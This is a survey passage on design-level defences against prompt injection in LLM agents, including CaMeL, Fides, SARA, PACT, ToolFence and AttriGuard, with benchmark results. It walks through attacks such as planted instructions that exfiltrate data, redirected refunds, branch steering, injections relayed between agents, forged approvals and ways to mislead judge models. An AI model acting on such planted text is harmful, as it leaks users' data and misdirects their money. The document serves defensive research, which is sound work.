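If an agent chooses its actions before reading a stranger's email, the email can't change them. The model that reads the email may still follow an instruction planted in it, but this matters much less if that model has no tools. The developer then doesn't have to recognize the attack or train a model to resist every wording of it.

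In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that do less.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

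The simplest way to apply the principle is to limit which abilities one agent combines. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that make an agent with all three fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, a rate that would be unacceptable in web security. Vendors' fixes for particular leaks also don't protect people who assemble their own agents from MCP tools.

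The invented shop's agent has the whole trifecta, because it reads customer records and tickets and can send email. Removing its email access would make the records much harder to steal, but the agent could still refund the wrong account, since that theft doesn't require sending private data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case better. It allows an unsupervised agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

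- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

The shop's agent needs all three, so under the rule an employee or some other reliable check would have to approve its refunds and emails. Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session, for example by losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The shop could let the agent read tickets and look up orders this way, then leave a draft refund for an employee. The rule is coarse, though, because it treats a refund to the original card and a refund to a stranger's account alike. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

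### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six finer ways to separate untrusted text from the agent's choice of actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Requests the developer did not foresee |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Changing course after reading |
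| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't divide neatly by document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads the untrusted text | The planner's view of the text |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program that calls tools and the reading model | Flexibility in cases the program doesn't cover |
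| Context minimization | Software removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Details of the message that the reply might need |

For a customer service chatbot, they suggest the action selector and context minimization. The shop could limit its agent to refunding the original card, resending a receipt or passing the ticket to an employee. This would make it impossible to redirect a refund to another account. Customers who had closed that card would have to wait for an employee.

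### One refund through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), writes its plan as a program and adds labels to the data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) both explain the design. Suppose an employee at the shop asks a CaMeL agent to refund the order in a ticket if the parcel has come back:

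1. A planning model receives the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, extracts an order number and a refund account, looks up the order and issues the refund if the parcel is back.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the ticket and labels the text with its source.
3. A "quarantined" model reads the ticket and returns the order number and the account. It has no tools, and the planning model never sees its answers.
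4. The interpreter labels both answers as derived from the ticket. It carries the labels over to anything it computes from them.
5. Before the refund runs, the interpreter checks the labels on its arguments against the shop's policy.

If the ticket also contains a planted request to email the customer list to an outsider, the agent doesn't send it, because the program has no step for that and the model that read the request can't add one.

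The altered account number is harder to stop, because the program needs an account number and the quarantined model returns the attacker's. CaMeL stops this refund only if the shop's policy requires the account to come from the shop's own records. The shop can write such a policy because CaMeL, unlike the shop's original safeguards, records where the account number came from.

Strict tracking also labels the card on file as dependent on untrusted text, because the interpreter found it using an order number from the ticket. The shop could reasonably make an exception here, since an attacker who named someone else's order would only send money to that customer's card. But someone has to think of the exception and write it down.

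### How Fides labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a Microsoft design that plans one step at a time instead of writing a whole program. Fides gives every piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. It uses these labels to enforce rules on where the data may go, an approach called information-flow control.

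When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was. Only people who could read every part may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, a summary of both has the label

{Ann, Bob, Cara} ∩ {Bob, Cara, Dev} = {Bob, Cara}

Two basic rules use these labels. A consequential call, such as a refund, may run only if it was based on trusted data. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The second rule can prevent leaks even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex unreleased sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them, has asked about sales. Once the agent has read both emails, only Alex may read what it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without asking.

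One untrusted ticket in the planner's conversation would make everything after it untrusted, and the agent could no longer issue a refund. Fides therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the text. If the planner does read it, it can make consequential tool calls for the rest of the run only with a person's approval.

A third option is to ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether the ticket is a refund request. A yes or no carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

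### What isolation costs

In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They found that 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none succeeded against Fides, after removing cases the benchmark had scored incorrectly. With Fides's rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open a variable and act on its contents.

The table shows how many tasks each agent completed with no attack present. It also gives the share of tasks that were "data dependent", meaning the right steps or answer depended on what the agent read.

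| AgentDojo setting | Data-dependent tasks | Completed, no protection | Completed, Fides with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Office | 5.0% | 75.0% | 59.0% |

The losses were largest in banking and Slack, where the agent most often had to read something before it could know what to do. In travel, GPT-4o instead had trouble using the variables, and Fides reached 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. The tested version didn't use restricted answers, which might have recovered some of the data-dependent tasks.

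CaMeL reduces task completion less with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a benchmark in which a main agent delegates professional tasks to four specialized agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

These designs have started to reach developers. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced Fides in May as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. GitHub's MCP server can now attach labels to its results, and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool has experimental support for enforcing them. The Agent Framework treats any data source that a developer forgets to label as trusted and public, so one oversight can quietly remove the protection. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

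### What an attacker can do without changing the plan

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted text can supply some of the details. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that if a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss, a planted calendar entry can't change the recipient but can rewrite the whole email. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap in CaMeL's policy for AgentDojo's payment tool. The gap would let an injection increase the amount paid.

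Plans also contain conditions, and false content can affect whether they are met. Suppose the shop's program refunds a late return if a manager has approved an exception. If the ticket falsely claims approval, the quarantined model may return "yes", and the program then issues the refund as written.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering" and demonstrates it on a CaMeL agent that operates a web browser. The agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

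In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested 74 configurations of such attacks, which succeeded 87.8% of the time against the CaMeL agent and 90.5% against an ordinary one. Isolation made almost no difference, but the researchers had designed the attacks to exploit this weakness. Their own system, COBRA, limits in advance which values and destinations each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to zero and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Similar limits would stop the shop's refunds from going to unfamiliar accounts but wouldn't prevent the false approval.

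The agent's choice of branch can also leak information. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), labels follow copied data but not the choice between branches, so an observer can learn one bit of a private note by seeing which branch the agent takes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of about this size. An attacker who could repeat this over many tickets would learn more.

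A poisoned document can cause harm without a tool call if it leads the agent to write a misleading summary that a person then acts on. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this.

### When one agent's data becomes another's instructions

Isolation can also fail between agents that are each protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents and asked the main one to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. Both the database agent and the main agent kept this text from their planning models. The main agent then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and planned the extra email.

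Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Most of the measured benefit went to older models because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without either defense, though stronger attacks might have succeeded against it.

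### Tasks that the content has to shape

The most serious objection is that keeping untrusted content away from the plan makes an agent less useful. *Trident* (2026) describes a user whose manager has forwarded a caterer's email containing an invoice and a few requests. The user tells the agent to take care of what the caterer asks for. No agent can write a full plan for this task until someone or something has read the email.

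*Trident* introduces a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. With GPT-4.1 and no attack present, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks and Fides without human approvals completed 4.4%. No attack succeeded against CaMeL. But in 574 of its 1,215 runs, with and without attacks, its policy blocked a call for depending on untrusted data, even though the call contained nothing from an attacker. The benchmark is meant to expose this weakness, so the scores are little evidence of how often it would matter in ordinary work.

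Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) defend isolation in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* by comparing how many tasks each agent can finish without asking a person for approval. They object to the usual comparison with an unprotected agent that acts freely, because many real products ask a person to approve every consequential action. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without interruption. Fides finished 50.1%, and their own version, which plans around the rules, finished 59.1%.

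Their agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text once, instead of approving each action that follows from it. An email with ten chores then needs only one decision. But if the user overlooks a line that an attacker planted in the email, the agent trusts that line too.

Another reply is that a plan can cover many possibilities. Foerster and colleagues had a planner that could not see the screen write programs for using a computer. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of each program never ran. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, which is impressive for planning without seeing the screen but still a large loss.

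A planner can also revise its plan even if it receives only a little information from the untrusted text. *Kaer* (2026) lets an agent repair a failed plan using a fixed list of failure conditions, so a malicious agent can report one of those conditions but can't add its own message.

*Trident* applies the same idea to reading. Its planner sends a quarantined model questions with restricted answers, and ordinary software counts the bits in each answer toward a total limit. A choice among n options counts as log₂ n bits, so identifying which of three known suppliers sent an invoice uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The software also counts feedback, such as whether a call failed. If the limit is b bits and everything else stays the same, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different sequences of actions.

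Across four models, this system completed 54% to 74% of the benchmark's tasks under attack. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call, and at most 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything. The protection came from hiding the text, limiting the permitted calls and asking the user about once per run. The budget contributed little. The typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, and even 24 bits allow almost 17 million sequences.

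### How many useful tasks can an agent plan before it reads?

Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks depend on what the agent reads, and the available counts differ. Costa and colleagues classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as not depending on it. The share ranges from 38 of 40 office tasks to nine of 16 banking tasks. *Trident* and AgentDyn, another recent benchmark, both criticize AgentDojo for having so few data-dependent tasks. Neither set of tasks comes from a record of what people ask agents to do.

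Researchers disagree even about email assistants. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data decide which actions it takes or in what order. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* uses an email assistant as its example of what it describes as the deepest open problem for these defences. A user asks the agent to read an email and add it to the calendar if it's a meeting request, so the agent's next action depends on untrusted content.

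The meeting request may be easier than that suggests, because the user has already named the action and the agent needs the email only to determine whether to take it. A plan with one yes-or-no branch can handle this, though a false email could still put a false meeting in the calendar. Tasks are much harder when the agent needs the email to determine which actions to take. In *Trident*'s tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system completed 89.5% of attacked runs on the 27 tasks outside this harder group. On the 18 tasks in the group, it completed only 22% to 41%, depending on the model.

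The shop's ordinary refunds are among the easier tasks because an employee can describe the steps before anyone opens the ticket. A request like "Sort out whatever this customer needs" is harder because the steps depend on what the ticket says.

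## Checking where each action and argument came from

When a task depends on what a ticket or an email says, the agent has to read the text before it can plan. Several designs from 2026 let the agent read everything and propose tool calls, then use a separate check to decide whether the user's request supports each call. Outside text may supply details the task needs, but it can't authorize anything. These designs fall between CaMeL and Fides, which hide the text from the planner, and ScopeGate, which checks calls against values approved in advance.

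### What a search result may decide

SARA, the system in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, enforces this distinction. When the user wants the quarterly report sent to Alice, SARA lets a search result supply the file's identifier but not add a second recipient. Outside text influences the agent in both cases, so a defence that only checks for influence would treat them alike.

In symbols, the paper's definition of a violation is roughly:

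Violation(c) = Execute(c) ∧ ¬Permitted(c | U, X)

Here c is a tool call, U is the user's request and X is the run so far. ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the formula describes a call that executes without being permitted. Outside text that prompts a call never makes it permitted, but doesn't make it forbidden either, which is why the agent may use the file identifier.

### How SARA reviews a call

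SARA first has a model turn the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted effects, their scope and any values the user gave. For the quarterly report, the contract would allow the agent to send that file to Alice. The contract doesn't list the steps, because nobody knows them yet.

Each tool output then goes to a probe, a separate model call that receives the output and the list of tools but not the user's goal. The probe determines whether the text alone would prompt a particular tool call, whether or not the text is malicious. An email address in a contact list is ordinary data, but if the same address appears in a request to forward the report there, SARA records the tool, the argument and the value. It keeps this record of origins until the task ends.

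Once the probe has found an instruction, SARA reviews every later call that would have a real effect, and some lookups too. The call must pass three checks:

- **Goal:** the operation and its target fall within the contract.
- **Chain:** the objects it relies on come from earlier steps that SARA allowed and that succeeded.
- **Arguments:** each value comes from the user's request, from one of those earlier steps or from a harmless default.

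If a call fails, SARA sends the reason back to the agent, which can try something else.

Attackers can exploit a check that counts earlier steps as evidence. If an address they planted turns up again in the result of a legitimate search, it would seem to have a trustworthy source. Under SARA's "No-History-Promotion" rule, a value that first arrived as part of an instruction gains no authority by appearing again. The agent can use it only if the user's request independently supports it.

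SARA protects less well against the bill with an altered account number. If the probe finds no instruction in the bill, the review never starts and the payment goes ahead. If the probe counts "please pay this account" as an instruction, it will do the same for a genuine bill, which contains the same words. The paper places attacks that work purely through false data outside SARA's scope.

### AgentDyn and helpful instructions from strangers

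The researchers tested SARA on AgentDojo and on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that extends AgentDojo to shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. In AgentDyn, the agent has to change its plan as it learns more. *StepGuard* adds that the tasks are longer and include helpful instructions from third parties. *ToolFence* describes such a case, in which a website emails the user a login code and tells the agent to enter it on a confirmation page, so an agent that ignored every outside instruction could not log in.

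Ma and colleagues classify only 18 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as fully specified by the user. In another 30, the agent gets some details from the content it reads, and in the remaining 12, that content determines which action it takes.

The table gives results from the SARA study with GPT-4o mini. The columns for completed tasks cover runs without an attack. IPIGuard, one of the defences, plans the agent's tool calls in advance and allows only limited changes.

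| Defence | Tasks completed, AgentDojo | Tasks completed, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 65.0% | 15.79% | 16.07% |
| IPIGuard | 69.9% | 42.6% | 1.39% | 0.71% |
| CaMeL | 40.9% | 25.3% | 0.11% | 0.12% |
| AttriGuard | 59.1% | 47.0% | 0.48% | 1.02% |
| SARA | 66.7% | 56.0% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

IPIGuard lowers the share of tasks completed by 2.5 percentage points on AgentDojo and by 22.5 on AgentDyn. The drop is larger on AgentDyn because a plan made in advance fits its tasks badly. SARA lowers the share by 5.8 points on AgentDojo and 9.0 on AgentDyn.

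With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, SARA reduced attack success from 33.3% to 0.62% on AgentDojo and from 30.9% to 0.63% on AgentDyn. CaMeL stopped slightly more attacks in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, but it lost two to five times as many completed tasks as SARA.

Studies report different figures for AgentDyn. The SARA researchers ran 141 tasks, while Ma and colleagues and *PI-Hunter* (2026) both describe 60. Ma and colleagues also report that AgentDyn's creators found that CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. CaMeL needs policies for each set of tools, so differences in setup may explain some of this. CaMeL's losses on AgentDyn are clearly large, but their exact size is uncertain.

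### What SARA costs and which parts matter

Each attempt in the SARA study combined a user's task, an attacker's goal and one of four standard wordings. An attempt succeeded if the attacker achieved the goal in the simulated environment. There were 3,528 attempts on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn, and the highest success rate, 0.63%, amounts to about 33 successes. But the researchers did not revise the wordings to get past SARA. Adaptive attacks, which are revised in this way, have badly weakened other defences with results this good, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

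SARA also requires more computation. On attacked tasks with GPT-4o mini, it used 1.91 times as much input text as an unprotected agent on AgentDojo and 2.21 times as much on AgentDyn. The extra text came from the reviews and from replanning after refusals. Some other models recovered from refusals less well. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, completed 51.5% of AgentDyn's tasks without SARA and 38.3% with it.

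The researchers removed one part of SARA at a time to measure its contribution with GPT-4o mini:

| Version of SARA | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, AgentDyn | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDojo | Tasks completed under attack, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.06% | 0.17% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| No probe or record of origins | 3.37% | 3.02% | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| No veto from the argument check | 2.49% | 2.73% | 64.5% | 56.5% |
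| No rule against repetition | 0.65% | 0.75% | 64.8% | 54.6% |
| No evidence from earlier steps | 0.00% | 0.12% | 53.5% | 42.1% |

The argument check matters because an attacker can keep the same operation and change only the recipient. Evidence from earlier steps lets the agent use values that the user couldn't supply, such as file identifiers. This evidence doesn't stop attacks, but without it the agent finished far fewer tasks.

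### PACT's rules for each argument

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, which gives every argument of every tool a role and sets a minimum level of trust for that role. PACT doesn't depend on finding instructions in outside text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page may determine the body of the email, which has the role "content", but not the recipient, which is a "target" and must come from the user or a more trusted source. Commands and passwords also have strict rules.

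Each value carries a record of its sources O and a trust level τ. As in Fides, a combined value takes the lowest trust level of its parts, and it keeps all their sources:

(O₁, τ₁) + (O₂, τ₂) → (O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂))

PACT tracks the source of text across steps, so text from a web page is still identified as such after the agent has summarized, saved and reloaded it. In a controlled test, removing this tracking across steps reduced the share of attacks that PACT blocked from 100% to 80%.

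Fan and colleagues prove that a check with a single trust rule for the whole call can't do the same job. It must either block every email that contains web text, including the summary, or allow web text and let an attacker's page choose the recipient. They put CaMeL and Fides in this category, which seems unfair to CaMeL, since its policies can examine the source of a single argument. They compared PACT with their own simplified versions of both systems on 17 small scenarios. PACT got every scenario right, but the researchers had supplied the correct source for every value.

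In a fuller test on AgentDojo, software assigned the roles and sources automatically. With GPT-4o mini and no attack, PACT completed 46.4% of tasks, CaMeL completed 30.9%, and an unprotected agent completed 59.8%. Across five models, PACT's completion rate was 7 to 16 percentage points higher than CaMeL's.

The evidence on security is thinner. In the paper's results table, PACT stops every attack, but the text gives 96.3% for two of the models. There were only 27 attacker goals, and judging by the percentages, the unprotected models already resisted 24 to 26 of them. PACT could therefore stop at most three more attacks per model.

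Automatic labelling is PACT's main weakness. On 20 real MCP tools, it gave 87.1% of arguments the right role and 77.4% of values the right source. Some mistakes only block legitimate work, but giving a value too high a trust level can let an attack through. In a test that deliberately labelled every target as content, PACT stopped only 40% of attacks.

By default, PACT would block payment of the bill from the start of this report, whether or not anyone had altered it, because the account number is a target and the file it came from counts as an external source. The developer could add a trusted procedure to approve the account, perhaps by comparing it with a list of known payees. PACT also doesn't check the content itself, so false claims from an attacker's web page could still end up in the email to the boss.

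### ToolFence and the right source for a value

*ToolFence* handles bills more flexibly. When a user asks to pay the recipient named in a particular file, a model that receives only the request and trusted tool descriptions writes a permission for one payment of the requested amount to that recipient. Fixed software then checks each call against the permission. If a message from elsewhere supplies a different account, the payment fails, even though the agent chose the right tool and amount.

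The paper calls this kind of attack "within-tool hijacking". It classifies 85 of AgentDojo's 629 pairs this way. Another 524 require a tool that the user's task doesn't need, and 20 are unclear. But if an attacker alters the bill itself, the account number comes from the right file, so ToolFence accepts it.

If the original permission leaves out a step that turns out to be necessary, a separate reviewing model decides whether the user's request justifies adding it. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B, the agent completed 44.3% of attacked tasks with these additions and 35.8% without them. Checking the arguments prevented the most attacks. Without those checks, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

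The researchers tested ToolFence against several kinds of attack. These are the attack success rates with Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and type of attack | No defence | CaMeL | AttriGuard | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, planted instructions | 21.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ASB, planted instructions and poisoned memory | 40.2% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox, poisoned tool descriptions | 38.1% | 12.3% | 16.4% | 6.1% |
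| AgentLAB, attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 35.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

Without attacks, ToolFence completed 64.3% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 66.3% for an unprotected agent. On 200 AgentDojo cases, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long.

The AgentLAB attacks are much harder to stop. They split an instruction across several records, so that the harmful action seems to follow from the legitimate steps before it. ToolFence's failure rate against them ranged from 20.1% to 38.3% across three models. The attacks had been optimized against another model and were reused unchanged, so attacks designed for ToolFence might succeed more often.

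### What if the record of the source is wrong?

PACT and ToolFence depend on a record of where each value came from, and ordinary software faults can make that record wrong. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) presents a system of the same name that addresses this problem for structured data such as risk scores. The system allows an action only if it would remain safe under every plausible error in the record.

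In the paper's example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is recorded as coming from a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60. But that label may be out of date, and the score may have come from a sanctions screen, which has a limit of 0.52. The score may also be too low by up to 0.10. Either error alone would leave the transaction within its limit. With both, the score could be as high as 0.56, which is over the 0.52 limit, so CAGE sends the decision to a person.

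This caution leaves a lot of work for human reviewers. On one set of real card transactions, the exact version of CAGE approved 57% of decisions and left the rest for review. CAGE also needs fresh data, because scores for the same card drifted beyond the assumed 0.10 after about ten seconds. Delattre and colleagues do not claim that CAGE resists prompt injection or covers harm from several steps, and their guarantee excludes records with invented identities. CAGE could support the other checks but not replace them.

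### Asking what caused a call

Other defences, such as *AttriGuard* (2026), test what caused a proposed action. According to *ToolFence*, AttriGuard replays the agent's decision with the influence of outside text reduced. If the agent still proposes the same call, AttriGuard treats the call as serving the user.

But legitimate tool results cause actions too. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send money to Alice. The agent may need to look up Alice's account number before it can pay her. The lookup then influences the payment, although the user chose the recipient.

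They built 24 cases, each in two matched versions with the same final action. The user's request contained the necessary value, such as the account number, in one version, and a legitimate tool supplied it in the other. They then calculated a score that measures how much support the action loses when each piece of text is removed in turn. The score comes from CausalArmor, an attribution defence they reconstructed from its published description because they couldn't get the relevant code.

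With both scoring models, moving the value to a tool result made the legitimate action look more like an attack in all 24 cases. An unauthorized action, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, still looked more suspicious on average, so the score carries useful information. But the harmless change of source shifted the score more than the change from an authorized action to an unauthorized one. A threshold that never flagged a legitimate action caught only 12 of 48 unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 18 of 48 with the other.

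Ahad and colleagues also ran AttriGuard 240 times on authorized actions and 240 times on unauthorized ones. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized actions and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones. AttriGuard therefore blocked a lot of legitimate work in these cases, with no clear sign that it was better at blocking attacks. The difference between the two rates isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that AttriGuard blocks legitimate work more often than attacks.

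Part of the problem was how AttriGuard selects calls for closer review. A call that exactly matches one from the replay passes automatically. In these tests, 57.5% of unauthorized actions passed this way, compared with 29.2% of authorized ones. Among the calls that reached review, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorized ones and 66% of the authorized ones.

AttriGuard did better when the researchers let agents finish their tasks. They ran 14 tasks five times each with outside text that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and in 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted in 12 of 13 runs. The agent never recovered in the nine runs where AttriGuard blocked the legitimate action. The conflicting text stayed the same throughout and wasn't adapted to the defence.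 Even so, AttriGuard can evidently prevent harm without measuring authority directly.

### Can an attacker mislead the judge?

Most of these systems rely on a model's judgement, although none of them asks a model whether text is malicious. SARA uses models to interpret the user's request, find instructions in tool outputs and decide whether a call has enough support. ToolFence uses them to write permissions and review missing ones. PACT uses a model to work out where a value came from when simpler matching fails. If an attacker can mislead these models, the checks that depend on them may approve the wrong call.

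SARA and ToolFence handle part of this well. Both interpret the user's request before any outside text arrives, so a planted email can't influence the contract or the first permission. ToolFence then enforces its permissions with fixed software, which planted instructions can't override. A model could still misunderstand the user, but an attacker would have less control over the misunderstanding.

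SARA's probe is more exposed because it has to read the attacker's text. If an attacker words an instruction so that the agent follows it but the probe classifies it as plain information, the full review never starts. The experiment without the probe doesn't measure this risk, because that version of SARA still reviewed every call with a real effect. Misclassifications by the probe could let through far more than the about 3% of attacks that succeeded there. The paper cites earlier work in which injections manipulated models used as detectors or judges, but it doesn't report an attack designed to manipulate SARA's own models.

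ToolFence's reviewing model has made mistakes of this kind. In some of the long AgentLAB attacks, the planted records made a malicious action look necessary to the task, and the reviewer approved permissions that were too broad. The attacker didn't need to give the reviewer any instructions to cause this.

The user's request can also be wrong. In a separate test, ToolFence's strictest permissions let through five of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as the new landlord's. ToolFence correctly recorded that the number came from the user. The paper treats this as an inherent limit of checking where values came from, because the record can't show whether someone deceived the user.

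## The case that no fixed rule can tell a legitimate request from an attack

ToolFence could trace the false landlord's account number to the user's request, but that record didn't show that someone had lied to the user. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that this problem is general. Whether a request is legitimate usually depends on a fact about the world, such as whether a manager approved it, and an attacker can assert that fact as easily as an honest person can. A rule strict enough to stop every such attack would also block some legitimate requests.

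### Contextual integrity

The argument builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy in Context* (2009). The theory holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its context. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) gives the example of medical details that a health app may properly receive, but that would violate privacy if shared with a restaurant-booking service.

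The theory describes each flow with five parameters. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), all five must fit the norms for the flow to be appropriate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same parameters to an agent's actions, such as sending an email or making a payment. Suppose the invented shop gets an email saying that a manager has approved a refund for a coat returned three months late:

| Parameter | Meaning | In the refund email |
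|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who the request comes from | A customer passing on a manager's decision |
| Recipient | Who gets the information or money | The same customer |
| Subject | Whom it concerns | The person who bought the coat |
| Information type | What kind of information or action it is | A refund after the deadline |
| Transmission principle | The condition that makes it acceptable | A manager approved an exception |

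If everything in the last column is true, the agent should issue the refund. But the only evidence for the manager's approval is the customer's own email.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe many known attacks as false values for one of these parameters. Text disguised as a system message gives a false sender, and an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. An attack therefore only has to describe a situation in which the harmful action would be the right one, and doesn't need to contain a command.

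### The impossibility argument step by step

The argument assumes that the agent has no independent way to check what it reads:

1. Whether an action is appropriate depends on facts that the agent can't observe directly.
2. If a true claim would justify the action, an attacker can make the same claim falsely.
3. Without an independent check, the agent has the same information in both cases.
4. Any rule must therefore treat the two cases alike. If it accepts the claim, the attack succeeds. If it rejects the claim, an honest request fails.

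An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement of what the user would want without changing the five parameters. In one of the paper's examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If the claim is true, confirming the meeting probably helps the user.

The May 2026 version of the paper called this an informal argument. The November version adds a theorem. It compares a situation where an action is appropriate with an attack that gives the agent exactly the same information. If the agent acts with probability p in one situation, it must do so in the other, so

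P(acts in the attack) + P(blocks the legitimate request) = p + (1 − p) = 1

An agent that grants 30% of claims like the coat customer's would grant 30% of the false ones and refuse 70% of the true ones. A more capable model couldn't lower both error rates, because nothing available to it distinguishes the true claims from the false ones.

The theorem is mathematically simple and matters only where such pairs of situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it doesn't prove every deployment has them, and that a trusted verifier could remove the ambiguity. The "always" in their title also assumes that attackers can invent an open-ended range of situations while each verification method covers only some of them. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

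The theorem also does not show which error is worse. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the shop £20 in lost goodwill and paying a false claim costs £180. Accepting unverified claims is then cheaper than refusing them if fewer than one in ten is false. But a shop known to accept them will probably attract more false ones.

Some designers deliberately choose one of the two errors. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) proves that outside text in its agent's memory can't authorize anything beyond a basic level unless someone with authority endorses it, regardless of its content or how many copies an attacker plants. A rule like this would stop every forged approval in the shop's tickets, but also every real approval that arrived only in a ticket.

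That can block a lot of ordinary work. Ahad and colleagues also measured what supported the legitimate actions in an existing benchmark. The user's request was the main support in 75.0% of cases when the user had supplied a necessary value, but in 16.7% when the agent had to get the value from a tool.

### Emails that differ in one clause

To test existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails. In the attack version of each pair, the user has asked only for something like a summary of the inbox, and a clause in the email falsely claims that someone has already authorized the user's assistant to reply. In the benign version, the user has asked the assistant to send replies, and the email invites one. The two emails have nearly the same length and tone, and both mention the assistant, so that word alone doesn't identify the attack.

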